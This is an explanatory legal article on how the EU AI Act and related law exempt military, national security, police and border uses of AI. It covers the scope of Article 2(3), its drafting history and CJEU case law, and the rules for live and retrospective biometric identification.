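# National security and law enforcement exemptions in AI treaties and statutes

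## What the exemptions are and why states want them

National security and law enforcement exemptions free armed forces, intelligence services or police from all or part of a law on artificial intelligence (AI). Most AI laws have them, and so does the first binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024. (The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union.) As a result, two organisations can run the same software under very different rules.

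The same face-matching software, for example, can be sold to shops, police forces and intelligence agencies. The Israeli company Corsight sells to retailers as well as to police and government agencies, according to DIMSE, a database of Israeli security exports. The National Herald's *UK facial recognition rollout linked to Israeli tech used in Gaza* reports that Corsight and its partner Digital Barriers became one of three approved suppliers to British police after a six-month trial in Essex. It also cites a March 2024 New York Times report that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using systems linked to Corsight at checkpoints in Gaza. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* describes a pilot of similar software in five Asda stores in Greater Manchester, where the system alerts security staff when a shopper's face matches someone they have flagged before.

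Suppose that a supermarket, a police force and an intelligence service in one EU country each used remote biometric identification on a crowd, identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The EU's AI Act of 2024 would put them under three different sets of duties. The Act would allow the supermarket to do this under certain conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) class remote biometric identification as high-risk outside law enforcement, so the supplier must make sure the system is accurate and limit its risks, and the supermarket must keep a human overseeing it. These duties start only on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The EU postponed them through the July 2026 amendments,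 which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* summarises. Data protection law already applies and may prohibit the practice altogether.

The EU AI Act bans police from using AI to identify people in real time in public places unless they are looking for missing people or the victims of certain crimes, trying to stop an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or tracing suspects of listed serious crimes. Even then, they normally need prior permission from a judge or an independent authority. The ban took effect in February 2025, along with the Act's other prohibitions. A year later, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

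The intelligence service has no duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give a nearly identical example, in which an agency, or a private firm working for one, is outside the Act when it identifies people in real time to gather intelligence. But the supplier sells its product for both intelligence and police work, which makes it a dual-use system, so the supplier has to build it to the Act's standards.

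### Three kinds of exemption

The intelligence service in this example benefits from an **exclusion**, an exemption that puts a use wholly outside the law, so that none of its duties apply. What the police force has is an **exception**: the law still covers its work, and permits, under conditions, something that it otherwise prohibits or requires. A **disclosure exemption** leaves the duty in place but lets its result stay unpublished or unshared. Article 49(4) of the AI Act is one. Under it, high-risk systems for law enforcement go into a section of the EU's register that the public cannot open. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), lists it among the Act's many concessions to law enforcement. (Writers on the subject do not keep to these words. The "exception" in Vogiatzoglou's title is an exclusion.)

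The kind of exemption determines what can be checked afterwards, and by whom. When a police force relies on an exception, its application to a judge remains on record, so somebody can check later whether the force kept to the terms. Under a disclosure exemption, the regulator can still check, but journalists and the people concerned cannot. An exclusion leaves nothing to check under the AI law, so any control has to come from elsewhere.

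Legislators also have to decide what triggers an exemption. One option is the purpose of a use. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a private contractor can benefit, but an army system that the police borrow for crowd control comes back under the Act. The other option is who carries out the use. Vogiatzoglou reads the EU's highest court as having drawn such a line for communications data in 2020, when it placed what a state does for national security with its own means alone outside EU law, but applied EU law where the state makes telecoms companies store data for it. A test of who acts is easier to apply, but it exempts an agency's routine office software along with its espionage. A test of purpose follows the activity more closely, but somebody has to judge the purpose, often in secret.

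The AI Act's definition of law enforcement combines the two tests. It covers preventing, investigating and prosecuting crime, but only when law enforcement authorities do this themselves or have someone do it on their behalf. A supermarket that scans for known shoplifters for its own purposes is therefore not engaged in law enforcement, and the ban on live identification does not apply to it. The same scanning would become law enforcement if the supermarket did it on behalf of the police. That boundary may be getting harder to maintain. Woodhams (2026), in *‘Cowboy policing’*, reported campaigners' warnings about a facial recognition firm's new platform that spans shop-floor security and national police intelligence.

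### Defence, national security, public security and law enforcement

Defence is the work of the armed forces. Its core meaning is fairly clear, but its limits are less so. When EU governments were drafting the exclusion, ECNL (2022), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, objected that it was unclear whether the text extended beyond lethal force to activities such as peacekeeping and conflict prevention. National security is the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests against serious threats. Under the EU treaties, it is the sole responsibility of each member state. Public security is protection against crime and disorder in general, and the AI Act covers it. Law enforcement is the work police and similar bodies do to fight crime and protect public security. The Act also covers Europol and Frontex, the EU's agencies for police cooperation and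 borders.

EU lawyers take their definition of national security from a 2020 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others*. The case concerned French and Belgian laws on communications data, including rules that made telecoms companies store records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for all their customers. Paragraph 135 defines national security as the overriding interest in protecting the state's "essential functions" and whatever is fundamental to society. This includes preventing and punishing acts, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's basic constitutional, political, economic or social structures, and in particular acts that directly threaten the population or the state itself. The European Commission notes that in the court's case law neither road safety nor the organisation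 of the courts counts as national security.

In paragraph 136, the judges ranked national security above public security and the fight against crime, even serious crime. Threats to national security differ "by their nature and particular seriousness" from the general risk of tensions and disturbances, so a state may intrude further on people's rights to meet them. Under paragraph 137, a government may therefore order companies to keep everybody's traffic and location data for a limited time if it has solid grounds for thinking it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". To fight serious crime or protect public security, it may order only targeted retention of such data. The judges applied the national security threshold to automated analysis of the data as well, and they required that a court or an independent body be able to review a decision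 to order either general retention or automated analysis.

How much a state may do depends on whether national security or public security is at stake. Vogiatzoglou points out that EU legislation describes public security in nearly the same words as national security, as a matter of a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society, and that terrorism and cyberattacks can fall under both. The difference lies in how grave and how near the threat is, which depends on the situation at the time. But many duties in AI laws apply to a product before anyone has used it, when the developer cannot know what kind of threat it will be used against. A face-matching program that helps to find a bomber this year may help to find a burglar next year, and intelligence services and police increasingly work together.

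Terrorism is hard to classify because it is both the CJEU's example of a threat to national security and one of the AI Act's grounds for letting police identify people in real time. Police who scan a railway station for a bomber are using an exception and need authorisation, but if an intelligence service scans the same station, the exclusion may well apply, and then the Act requires no approval. In its guidelines, the European Commission takes the view that the Act applies whenever AI is used to prevent or investigate crime as part of police work. That helps with ordinary police forces, but less with a service that has both police and intelligence tasks. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the CJEU can settle the question.

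### The case for the exemptions

Protecting the country from attack is one of a government's first duties to its citizens, and they can hold it to account if it fails, which they cannot do with an AI regulator or treaty secretariat. On this view, the government should weigh the risks because it will bear the blame. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union reflects this principle by making national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 in the AI Act's preamble relies on that article to explain the Act's national security exclusion. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, took the idea further when it applied the La Quadrature judgment in April 2021. It reasoned that the EU was in no position to strike the balance between data protection and security because its powers over crime and public order were very limited.

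States also want exemptions to protect secrets. AI laws work largely by requiring documentation, such as registers, risk assessments, accuracy figures and explanations to the people affected. A hostile intelligence service could use these documents to learn what a country can and cannot see. An adversary who learns that a system fails on faces filmed from above, for example, can plan around it. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act refers to this concern as the "specific nature and operational needs" of national security activities. Secrecy alone supports an exemption from disclosure more than a full exclusion from the law, since an inspector with a security clearance could read the file without publishing it. Defenders of full exclusion can reply that every extra reader adds risk, especially when several states share a regulator, and that an agency facing an attack may not have time for approval procedures.

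States also deny that an exclusion leaves their services free to do as they like. In Recital 24 of the AI Act, the EU's legislators pointed to national rules on security work and, for weapons, to public international law, which they considered the better framework for the use of lethal force. The European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security, as Vogiatzoglou notes, and the court in Strasbourg has repeatedly applied it to surveillance. On Vogiatzoglou's reading, EU data protection law, despite its own exclusion for national security, still applies where an agency's data came from an internet provider or the police. The CJEU has also held that a state cannot escape EU law simply by invoking national security. If these laws work, an AI statute would mostly add a second layer of rules, designed for commercial products, to services that are already overseen by others.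 Yet governments have resisted some of the case law that makes this argument persuasive. In 2021 they sought wording in a planned EU privacy regulation that would have excluded private companies' national security work too, and nearly the same wording is now in the AI Act.

The remaining argument is that states may not agree to rules without exemptions. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and few governments would join one that opened their intelligence services to foreign scrutiny. On this reasoning, a law that governs companies and perhaps the police is worth more than a complete one that never comes into force. The argument is more convincing for treaties than for EU legislation, since no single government can veto a regulation such as the AI Act, although a large enough group can block it. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions as ban on high-risk AI systems* reports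 on an investigation of more than 100 documents, including papers from EU governments' negotiations. France and others lobbied for police and border authorities to be free to use emotion recognition, and Greece wanted real-time biometric analysis in public spaces. It is harder to know whether these governments would have voted the Act down without the exemptions.

### Two criticisms

Civil-society groups' main objection is that the exemptions leave surveillance unregulated. Security services want AI for some of the uses that most threaten people's rights, such as identifying faces in a crowd, so exempting those uses weakens protection where people most need it. Computer Weekly reported that an ECNL study counted the AI Act's blanket national security exemption, which covers remote biometric identification, among five fundamental flaws in the Act. In a joint text with Stop Killer Robots, a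 campaign against autonomous weapons, ECNL warned that loopholes in the Act and in the Council of Europe's treaty could let governments use intrusive AI whenever they invoke national security. EU member states have no common definition of national security, and critics fear that governments will stretch the term to cover areas such as border control. Vogiatzoglou sees a bad precedent in the scandal over the phone spyware Pegasus, in which governments used broad national security claims to avoid EU oversight. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* extends the complaint to policing and borders, where the EU is building the infrastructure for "security AI" out of public view. Statewatch expects this to reinforce existing discrimination.

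The other criticism concerns the AI that states build, and it would apply even if no agency carried out surveillance. Some recent laws require companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, to assess and limit catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large damage. That risk depends on what a model can do and how well its developer controls it, whether the developer is a company or a state. A defence ministry or intelligence service that trained its own frontier model, or adapted a company's, could make the same mistakes as a company, but with easier access to weapons and fewer outsiders able to notice. Rules that bind only companies, or that exempt military uses, leave out some of the actors with the most resources. Rivalry between states would make this worse, because each has a reason to hurry and none can see what precautions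 the others are taking.

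## The EU AI Act's exclusion of military, defence and national security uses

Article 2 of the AI Act sets out whom and what the Act covers. Because of its third paragraph, an intelligence service that uses AI to scan a crowd has no duties under the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reprints that paragraph with the recitals that explain it. The first sentence of the paragraph preserves member states' powers over national security. The second excludes AI systems whose purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security, and the third extends this exclusion to systems that run outside the EU and send only their results into it.

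### The wording of Article 2(3)

The paragraph opens by excluding "areas outside the scope of Union law" from the Act. This adds little, because the EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power to. The same sentence provides that the Act will not "affect the competences of the Member States concerning national security". That wording follows Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union and carries over the old dispute about how far those competences extend. The CJEU may still disagree with a government that relies on it about what belongs to national security.

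The sentence about purposes excludes an AI system from the Act "where and in so far" somebody places it on the market, puts it into service or uses it exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission explains that a company places a system on the market when it first makes the system available commercially in the EU, even free of charge or through the cloud. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use, or starting to use one's own. The exclusion applies to each of these steps separately, so the Act can cover a company's sale of a product but not one customer's use of it. The sentence does not mention general-purpose models, and whether it also covers them is an open question.

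The scope of the exclusion depends mostly on the word "exclusively". A single customer with a civilian or police purpose is enough to bring the supplier under the Act. But the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the supplier writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A company that wants to stay outside the Act therefore has a reason to describe its product only as an intelligence tool, and a regulator who doubts this description would have to find out who bought the product. The word "exclusively" also applies to how a system is used. An operation that both gathers intelligence on a suspected bomber and builds a criminal case against him does not serve national security exclusively, so on the wording the Act should apply.

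The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" appears in all three sentences but does not always cover the same entities. In the sentence that protects member states' competences, it refers to entities that a member state has entrusted with national security tasks. In the sentences that exclude systems by purpose, it refers to anyone who carries out the activity. A start-up that develops a targeting system on its own initiative and offers it only to armies therefore seems to fall outside the Act, even if no government has hired it. ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a position paper from March 2022, criticised an earlier draft for leaving this case unclear. The Commission's guidelines mention only private operators that a member state has entrusted with such tasks, which may point to a narrower reading.

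The sentence about systems abroad is there because the Act otherwise applies to foreign suppliers and users whenever somebody uses their system's output in the EU. Without it, an American firm that ran face searches on its own servers for a European intelligence service would have duties under the Act, while a European firm doing the same work would not.

Recital 24 cites Article 4(2) for excluding both defence and national security, but refers to different law to govern each in place of the AI Act. Armies are subject to public international law, which is largely the same for all of them, while intelligence services are subject to national rules that differ across the 27 member states. Neither is a close substitute for the Act. International law limits how a state may fight but contains little on how a company should test a face recognition program before delivering it, and a national intelligence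 law can regulate who may order surveillance without covering the software's accuracy. ECNL had asked the legislators to name humanitarian law and human rights law in the recital, but they kept the general phrase "public international law", which includes both.

### How the exclusion grew

The Commission's original proposal excluded much less. The table follows the text through its main versions.

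| Date | Version | Purposes outside the Act | "Exclusively"? | "Regardless of the type of entity"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | Military | Yes | No |
| Late 2021 | Slovenian Presidency | Military, national security | Yes | No |
| December 2022 | Council position | Military, defence, national security | No | Yes |
| November 2023 | Spanish Presidency's compromise | Military, defence | No | Yes |
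| December 2023 | Council text tabled in the last negotiations | Military, defence | Yes | Yes |
| 2024 | Final Act | Military, defence, national security | Yes | Yes |

Most of the widening happened in the Council of the EU (not the Council of Europe), where member states' governments negotiate laws. The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) describes the new text as a clarification of the Act's scope. The investigation behind the lobbying reports mentioned earlier, *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), quotes the minutes of a private ambassadors' meeting on 18 November 2022, where France's representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". At a later meeting, eight other governments, including Italy, Sweden and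 Hungary, backed the French position.

The governments had already used the wording about entities in their negotiating position on the ePrivacy Regulation, the planned EU privacy regulation mentioned earlier. The Council of the EU adopted that position in February 2021, four months after the CJEU's judgments on communications data. *Data retention, location data, cookie banners*, by the digital rights network EDRi, quotes the passage that excluded national security and defence operations "regardless of who is carrying out those activities", including private operators acting at a public authority's request. According to a Council note from the weeks before, the Presidency added similar words to a recital to match the article. The ePrivacy Regulation had still not been adopted at the end of 2024, months after the AI Act became law.

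Parliament resisted the exclusion until late 2023. In a Council of the EU note of 17 October 2023, the Spanish Presidency offered governments two softer options. One was a sentence leaving member states' responsibility for defence and national security intact "in line with EU law". The other kept the full exclusion for defence and borrowed more flexible language on national security from the Data Act, another recent EU law. The Presidency also suggested citing the CJEU's case law in the recitals, which would have made that case law harder to ignore, but Recital 24 does not cite it.

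By 24 November the Presidency had concluded that Parliament had no room to accept the Council's wording. Its note to the ambassadors kept the exclusion for defence but replaced the one for national security with a provision to respect member states' competences. At this stage the provision also covered public security, which brought it close to ordinary policing. Henning, in *The Member States’ Wish List*, published the text that the Council then tabled in the final round of talks in December. That text no longer mentioned public security, but its exclusion by purpose still did not cover national security.

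The exclusion was back in the version that the Presidency sent to ambassadors on 26 January 2024. In its covering note, the Presidency wrote that the compromise now made it clear "that national security is excluded", and described the new wording as fine-tuning to match other recent EU laws. But the change also affected who was excluded. Under the December text, a private contractor working for an intelligence agency could have relied only on the promise about competences, which would have covered the contractor only as far as the CJEU's reading of those competences allowed. The final text gave the contractor its own exclusion. Agence Europe, reporting on the last day of talks, judged that the Council had the upper hand on security. A source in the Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that the fight over the exclusion had been among the toughest and that Parliament had lost it.

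Parliament did get the word "exclusively", which the Council had deleted in 2022, restored to the article. But the recital kept the Council's wording, and its opening sentence still excludes systems used for military, defence or national security purposes without that word. A government could cite that sentence to argue for a broader exclusion. The argument is unlikely to succeed, because a recital helps to interpret an article but cannot override it, and later sentences of the same recital bring systems with mixed purposes back under the Act.

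### One face recognition system, five situations

Suppose a company makes a system that can search live camera footage for known faces. Paragraphs 22 to 28 of the Commission's guidelines, read with recital 24, settle most questions about how the company's choice of customers affects whether the Act applies. The guidelines formally concern the Act's prohibitions, but the exclusion has the same limits for the Act's other duties.

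If a company sells a system only to an intelligence service, neither the company nor the service has any duties under the Act. The service also has none if it builds the system itself. The law is less clear if the service finds a match and passes the name to the police, a case the Commission does not discuss in these paragraphs. Officers who only receive a tip are arguably not using the system. But if the service ran the search at the police's request, it was probably acting on their behalf, which the Act's definition of law enforcement covers.

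If the company also sells the system to the police, it becomes a dual-use system, and the company must make it comply with the Act. The intelligence service may still use it for national security, including in ways that the Act forbids to the police. The company may sell live identification to both, because the Act's prohibition on it applies only to use. One compliant version can serve both customers, and Recital 24 does not require a second. The company needs another only if an agency wants something that the Act's standards rule out. In Verfassungsblog, Vogiatzoglou expects suppliers in this position to have to develop both a compliant and a non-compliant version, but doubts that building the non-compliant one would be profitable.

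A military AI system comes under the Act if it is used for policing, even temporarily. If an army lent the police a camera system for live identification for a week, the police would be responsible for it as the new user. The Commission expects them to make the system comply, or to verify before they start that it already does. This could be very difficult, because the army's supplier had no duty to write the documentation that the Act requires, and the training data may be secret. The high-risk requirements do not apply yet, but the police would need an exception to the ban on live identification from the first day. The Act would still apply if soldiers operated the cameras on the police's behalf.

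As in the Commission's example, a contractor running a system for an intelligence agency is outside the Act as long as it works for national security purposes. The exclusion covers only that work. If the contractor ran cameras for the agency and also used them to look for shoplifters, the Act would apply to the second use.

The Commission considers the activities of Europol, Frontex and the EU's other security agencies to fall under the Act. It gives no reason in the paragraph stating this, but an obvious one is that Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union reserves national security to the member states, and recital 23 of the Act expressly applies the Act to EU bodies. The position is harder to reconcile with the words "regardless of the type of entity" in the exclusion, which makes no exception for EU agencies. It also cannot hold for everything the EU does, because recital 24 mentions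 the common defence policy among the reasons for the exclusion. A Frontex officer who uses AI to identify people at a border is therefore under the Act, while a soldier on an EU military mission may not be. Neither Article 2(3) nor the guidelines directly answers ECNL's question about peacekeeping, or a similar one about civilian staff on such missions.

### Private companies and the Court of Justice

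The contractor's freedom is the part of the exclusion most open to legal challenge, because in 2020 the CJEU distinguished a state's own security measures from duties it imposes on private companies. ITPro's *‘National security’ can’t be used as an excuse to bypass privacy laws* quotes the Advocate General, who advises the judges, as reasoning that EU law applies once a state requires private parties to cooperate, because EU privacy rules bind those parties.

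Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) disregards this distinction by excluding national security work regardless of who does it. Vogiatzoglou treats the case law as part of EU primary law, which ranks above regulations such as the AI Act, and thinks a future ruling could bring the Act back into line with that case law.

The Act's exclusion covers contractors, and the Commission writes in its guidelines that the exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on who operates it. This approach conflicts with the Court's 2020 judgments. The Commission cites those judgments in its paragraphs on the exclusion but does not mention what the Court decided about private companies.

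The conflict may not make the clause unlawful. In 2020 the judges were interpreting the ePrivacy Directive, which already regulated how telecoms companies handled data. They had to decide whether a government could exempt those companies by giving them a security task. The AI Act is a new law, and legislators are normally free to regulate less than the treaties allow. They could have excluded private contractors simply because governments insisted. Vogiatzoglou's argument is stronger against the justification in recital 24. If Article 4(2) does not reserve private companies' security work to the member states, it cannot by itself justify excluding that work from the Act.

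The reach of the 2020 rule is also uncertain. The telecoms companies were third parties whom the state had compelled to store or hand over their own customers' data. A contractor that operates cameras for an agency has chosen the job and acts more like an extension of the agency. A vendor that only delivers software is further still from the telecoms cases. In *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou (2025) call the test of private involvement problematic because public and private bodies increasingly work together on security, and they find that the case law does not account for newer tools such as spyware. They would rather have the application of EU law depend on whom a measure affects than on who carries it out.

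A case would probably begin in a national court. Someone a contractor had scanned might sue the contractor, or a regulator might fine it, and the contractor would then rely on Article 2(3). If the national court referred the question to the CJEU, the CJEU would have to decide whether its rule on private companies comes from the treaties or only from the wording of the ePrivacy Directive. If the rule comes from the directive, the exclusion would apply as written. If it comes from the treaties, the CJEU would have to decide whether a state that hires a contractor is still acting by itself and, if not, whether "regardless of the type of entity" can be read narrowly enough to keep the exclusion compatible with the treaties. Either way, the judges could ask whether the purpose really was exclusively national security, since the CJEU interprets security derogations strictly. The answer would depend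 on the facts, and the agency would hold most of the evidence.

Much of the contractor's work would remain under data protection law in the meantime. When the Council proposed its ePrivacy exclusion, the EDPB (2021), the board of EU data protection authorities, objected that it was at odds with a consistent European framework. But it added that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would then apply to the companies. Article 2(7) of the AI Act likewise leaves the GDPR in place. The exclusion removes the AI Act's own ban on live identification and its rules on accuracy, documentation and human oversight.

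### Pegasus and the problem of proof

Beyond the legal conflict, ECNL's position paper, which EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and several other groups endorsed, argued that an AI Act would not tell governments how to run their security policy. The paper described the Act's requirements as basic ones, meant to ensure that a system is accurate, robust and secure, and works as its maker specifies. It argued that dropping them for intelligence work would mean accepting less reliable software where mistakes can harm people most.

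The paper's main example was Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group that gives its operator access to everything on a target's phone. ECNL described Pegasus as nominally for national security alone, but said governments had allegedly also used it for law enforcement, with human rights violations around the world. ECNL concluded that nobody can define in advance which technologies will serve only national security, and that a developer will not distinguish between a system for investigating organised drug crime and one for investigating a bomb threat. It proposed that any national security exemption should apply only where strictly necessary and proportionate, and should leave other EU law intact.

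Pegasus is not an obvious example of AI, and the Act's final wording partly addresses the complaint. Under recital 24, a comparable AI tool would fall under the Act as soon as it moved from intelligence work to ordinary criminal investigations. But somebody would have to notice the change, and a supplier that claims an exclusively national security purpose does not register its system or prepare the file that a regulator would otherwise read. The claim therefore removes much of the evidence that could disprove it. Pegasus kept its national security label for years after the practice had changed, and a regulator without such a file might not have noticed any sooner.

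The Council replied that an explicit exclusion creates certainty. In its note of November 2023, the Presidency called it imperative to state the exclusion explicitly, because doubts might persist about what national security covers. The final text does little to resolve those doubts, since neither the article nor the recital defines the term. The Commission did more in its guidelines, where it adopted the CJEU's definition, insisted that the exclusion covers only systems used "exclusively" for the excluded purposes, and kept ordinary police work under the Act.

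On that reading, some of the warnings go too far. Maggiore and colleagues write that police with national security concerns could now freely use AI surveillance on climate demonstrations. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the Act would still restrict such surveillance in ordinary protest policing. The warning would come true if a government declared the protesters a threat to national security and gave the surveillance to its intelligence service, and no court was willing to question the label. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer whom the journalists interviewed, expects the exemptions to have little practical effect, because constitutions and other national laws still protect people's rights. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel replied that such protection mostly starts after the violation, and that the people affected are often in no position to complain.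 Her point is fair, because the Act's main duties apply before anybody uses a system and would have added the earlier protection that those laws mostly lack.

### Military systems in civilian use

The rules on mixed purposes have become more important as Europe spends more on defence. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, March 2026) reports on systems that start in the military and may end up with police forces or other civilian users. The Act's articles never use the term "dual-use", but recital 24 and the guidelines do address such systems, so Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University was only partly right when he told Besliu that the Act does not explicitly address them. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify said more accurately that even brief civilian use of a military system triggers the Act.

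Critics doubt that the Act can do much once a military system moves to civilian use. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX warned that a system trained under military conditions may then fail to meet EU standards. Its training data might be secret, collected without consent, or skewed towards particular operations. Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi argued that checking a system when it enters the civilian market is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers gathered the data and trained the model. The Act also exempts civilian research before a product reaches the market, but civilian developers know that an assessment is coming and can keep records for it, whereas a military supplier may have kept no records or may not be allowed to share them.

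Gambula objected that military AI is still governed, because procurement, certification and operational standards are mandatory in practice. Those standards may well make a system reliable, but they are less likely to test for what a civilian regulator cares about, such as whether a face recognition program misidentifies some groups of people more often than others.

Besliu points to projects under the European Defence Fund, which pays for military research. The German company Hensoldt takes part in FaRADAI, an €18 million project on AI for military settings where data are scarce. The Spanish company Indra leads EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project to automate the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. Both companies also work on dual-use AI. Hensoldt makes mission computers that can connect military sensors to a civilian aircraft's electronics, though it told Besliu that nobody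 has deployed them for civilian purposes. Besliu does not document any EU-funded military system that has already moved into civilian use.

If one did, no EU institution would be responsible for tracking it. A Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the fund is an instrument for research and development and "does not go further than that". Gambula saw constitutional limits on any central EU oversight and suggested that national authorities adopt common European defence standards as a baseline, although they are free to decline them.

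## The EU AI Act's exceptions for police and border agencies

The AI Act applies to police and border agencies, even when they use software borrowed from the military. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers many of their tools, such as lie detectors, software that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend, and systems that help officials decide asylum claims. However, the Act gives these agencies exceptions to its bans and duties, as well as disclosure exemptions that keep much of their AI out of public view.

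Apart from the one for national security work, the Act's main exclusion in this field is Article 2(4), which exempts non-EU authorities and international organisations that use AI in police cooperation with the EU, provided they offer adequate safeguards for people's rights. Statewatch calls this an opening for "data-laundering". Its example is INSIGHT, an analytical platform on which Interpol hopes to match faces and other bodily features. A European force could send Interpol data and act on the results, although INSIGHT does not have to meet the Act's standards. Under Recital 22, the authorities that supervise the police should assess the safeguards, but the Act does not define "adequate".

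### Live identification in public places

In June 2023 the European Parliament came out in favour of a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU*. Governments wanted allowances for the police, including for predicting crime, as Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* reported during the negotiations. The compromise, Article 5(1)(h), bans live identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three aims:

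- finding victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable
- locating or identifying suspects and offenders for 16 listed types of crime, from terrorism and murder to environmental crime, if the national maximum sentence is at least four years

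The European Commission narrowly interprets the purposes for which the Act lets police use live facial recognition in public. In one example, police park a camera van outside a football stadium and compare faces with a watchlist of suspects, people of interest to intelligence services and vulnerable people. The Commission considers this illegal because nothing suggests that any particular person on the watchlist will come. In another, police look for a burglar whom several witnesses have described. Even though they limit the search to one neighbourhood and one weekend, it is illegal because ordinary burglary is not on the Act's list of crimes that justify such a search. Police could search a festival for a wanted drug trafficker if they had his photograph and reason to believe he would be there.

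Article 5(2) permits live identification only to "confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual", but police do not always need a name. If they know that a terrorist group plans an attack at a certain time and place, but not who will carry it out, the Commission would let them search for all the group's known members. Because the system must also scan everyone else who walks past, only the limits on time and area reduce the number of people it scans.

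The ban applies only in publicly accessible spaces, which include shops, stadiums and streets but not border crossing points, prisons or online spaces. A border guard can therefore scan faces at passport control without relying on an exception, but police would need one to do so in the airport's departure hall. Under Recital 33, the Act also does not require officers to get prior authorisation to identify someone who refuses, or is unable, to prove their identity during a check.

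### From national law to annual report

Police can use live identification for the three aims only if their country's parliament has passed a law allowing it. The law has to say which aims and crimes it covers, who can ask for authorisation and who can grant it. It can be stricter than the Act but not more permissive. The government must notify the Commission within 30 days of the law's adoption. Statewatch objected that the Act does not require the Commission to publish these laws, so a traveller might not know what to expect in another country. The Commission has promised to put them on a public website.

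The police force then carries out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment must describe the technology, the source of the reference images, the system's accuracy and the people affected, including passers-by. It must also consider less intrusive alternatives and explain how someone can complain about a mistaken match. The force must also register the system in the EU database, although in an urgent case it can do this afterwards.

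Each use then needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The court or authority must have objective evidence or clear indications that the use is necessary and proportionate, and it must limit the time, area and people concerned. The Commission would not normally accept a whole city as the area. It also doubts that a prosecutor or investigating judge who supervises the police work is independent enough. Its reason is that the CJEU ruled out prosecutors in a similar role in a 2021 case on communications data.

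A city can equip its main station with face recognition cameras without a judge's authorisation, which is needed only when police want to search for somebody. This makes sense if the equipment has to be ready for an emergency, but it also means that judges decide only on individual searches, not on whether the city should have the network.

In an urgent case, police can start using the system before they apply for authorisation, but they must apply within 24 hours. Recital 35 limits this to situations where asking beforehand was "effectively and objectively impossible". If the judge refuses, police must stop at once and delete the data and results. In the Commission's view, that includes a reference database they built for the search. It does not include input they had lawfully acquired under another law, according to the text of the recital reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection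 consultancy. Deletion does not help somebody whom officers have already stopped in the street, who is better protected by the rule that no decision with an adverse legal effect may rest solely on the system's output.

After each use, police notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Those authorities report annually to the Commission, which publishes aggregated figures. Police can leave out "sensitive operational data" (data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings), and Statewatch expects the public to get a "sanitised" version. The required figures cover requests and decisions, so they should show how often judges refuse. The Act does not expressly require figures on how many searches found the right person, though these would help show whether the exceptions are worth having.

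### Identification from recordings

The Act is much more permissive when police run biometric identification software on recorded footage instead of using it in real time. Article 26(10) treats this practice as high-risk but does not ban it. *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), a legal commentary on this distinction published by Verfassungsblog, asks in its subtitle whether the ban is "much ado about nothing".

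| | Live identification | Identification from recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes for which police may seek a suspect | 16 listed types, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
| New national law | Required | Not required by the Act |
| Who authorises a search | A court or an independent authority | A court, or an administrative authority subject to judicial review |
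| Latest time to apply | 24 hours after starting, in urgent cases only | 48 hours after starting, urgent or not |
| Searches without authorisation | None, apart from the urgent start | First identification of a potential suspect, based on objective facts linked to the offence |

The exception in the last row could cover one of the most obvious uses of the technology. Police who want to name an unknown robber from a shop's camera image are making a first identification, so they need no authorisation under the Act. Article 26(10) still forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person. Police must also record each use in the case file.

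The Act restricts live identification by police more tightly than identification from recorded footage, as one of the Commission's examples shows. Somebody organises a street protest without notifying the city, an offence that carries up to six months in prison in that country. Police could not use live identification to find the organiser, because the offence is not on the list of those that permit it. But the Act does not stop them from later comparing street camera footage with photographs on social media.

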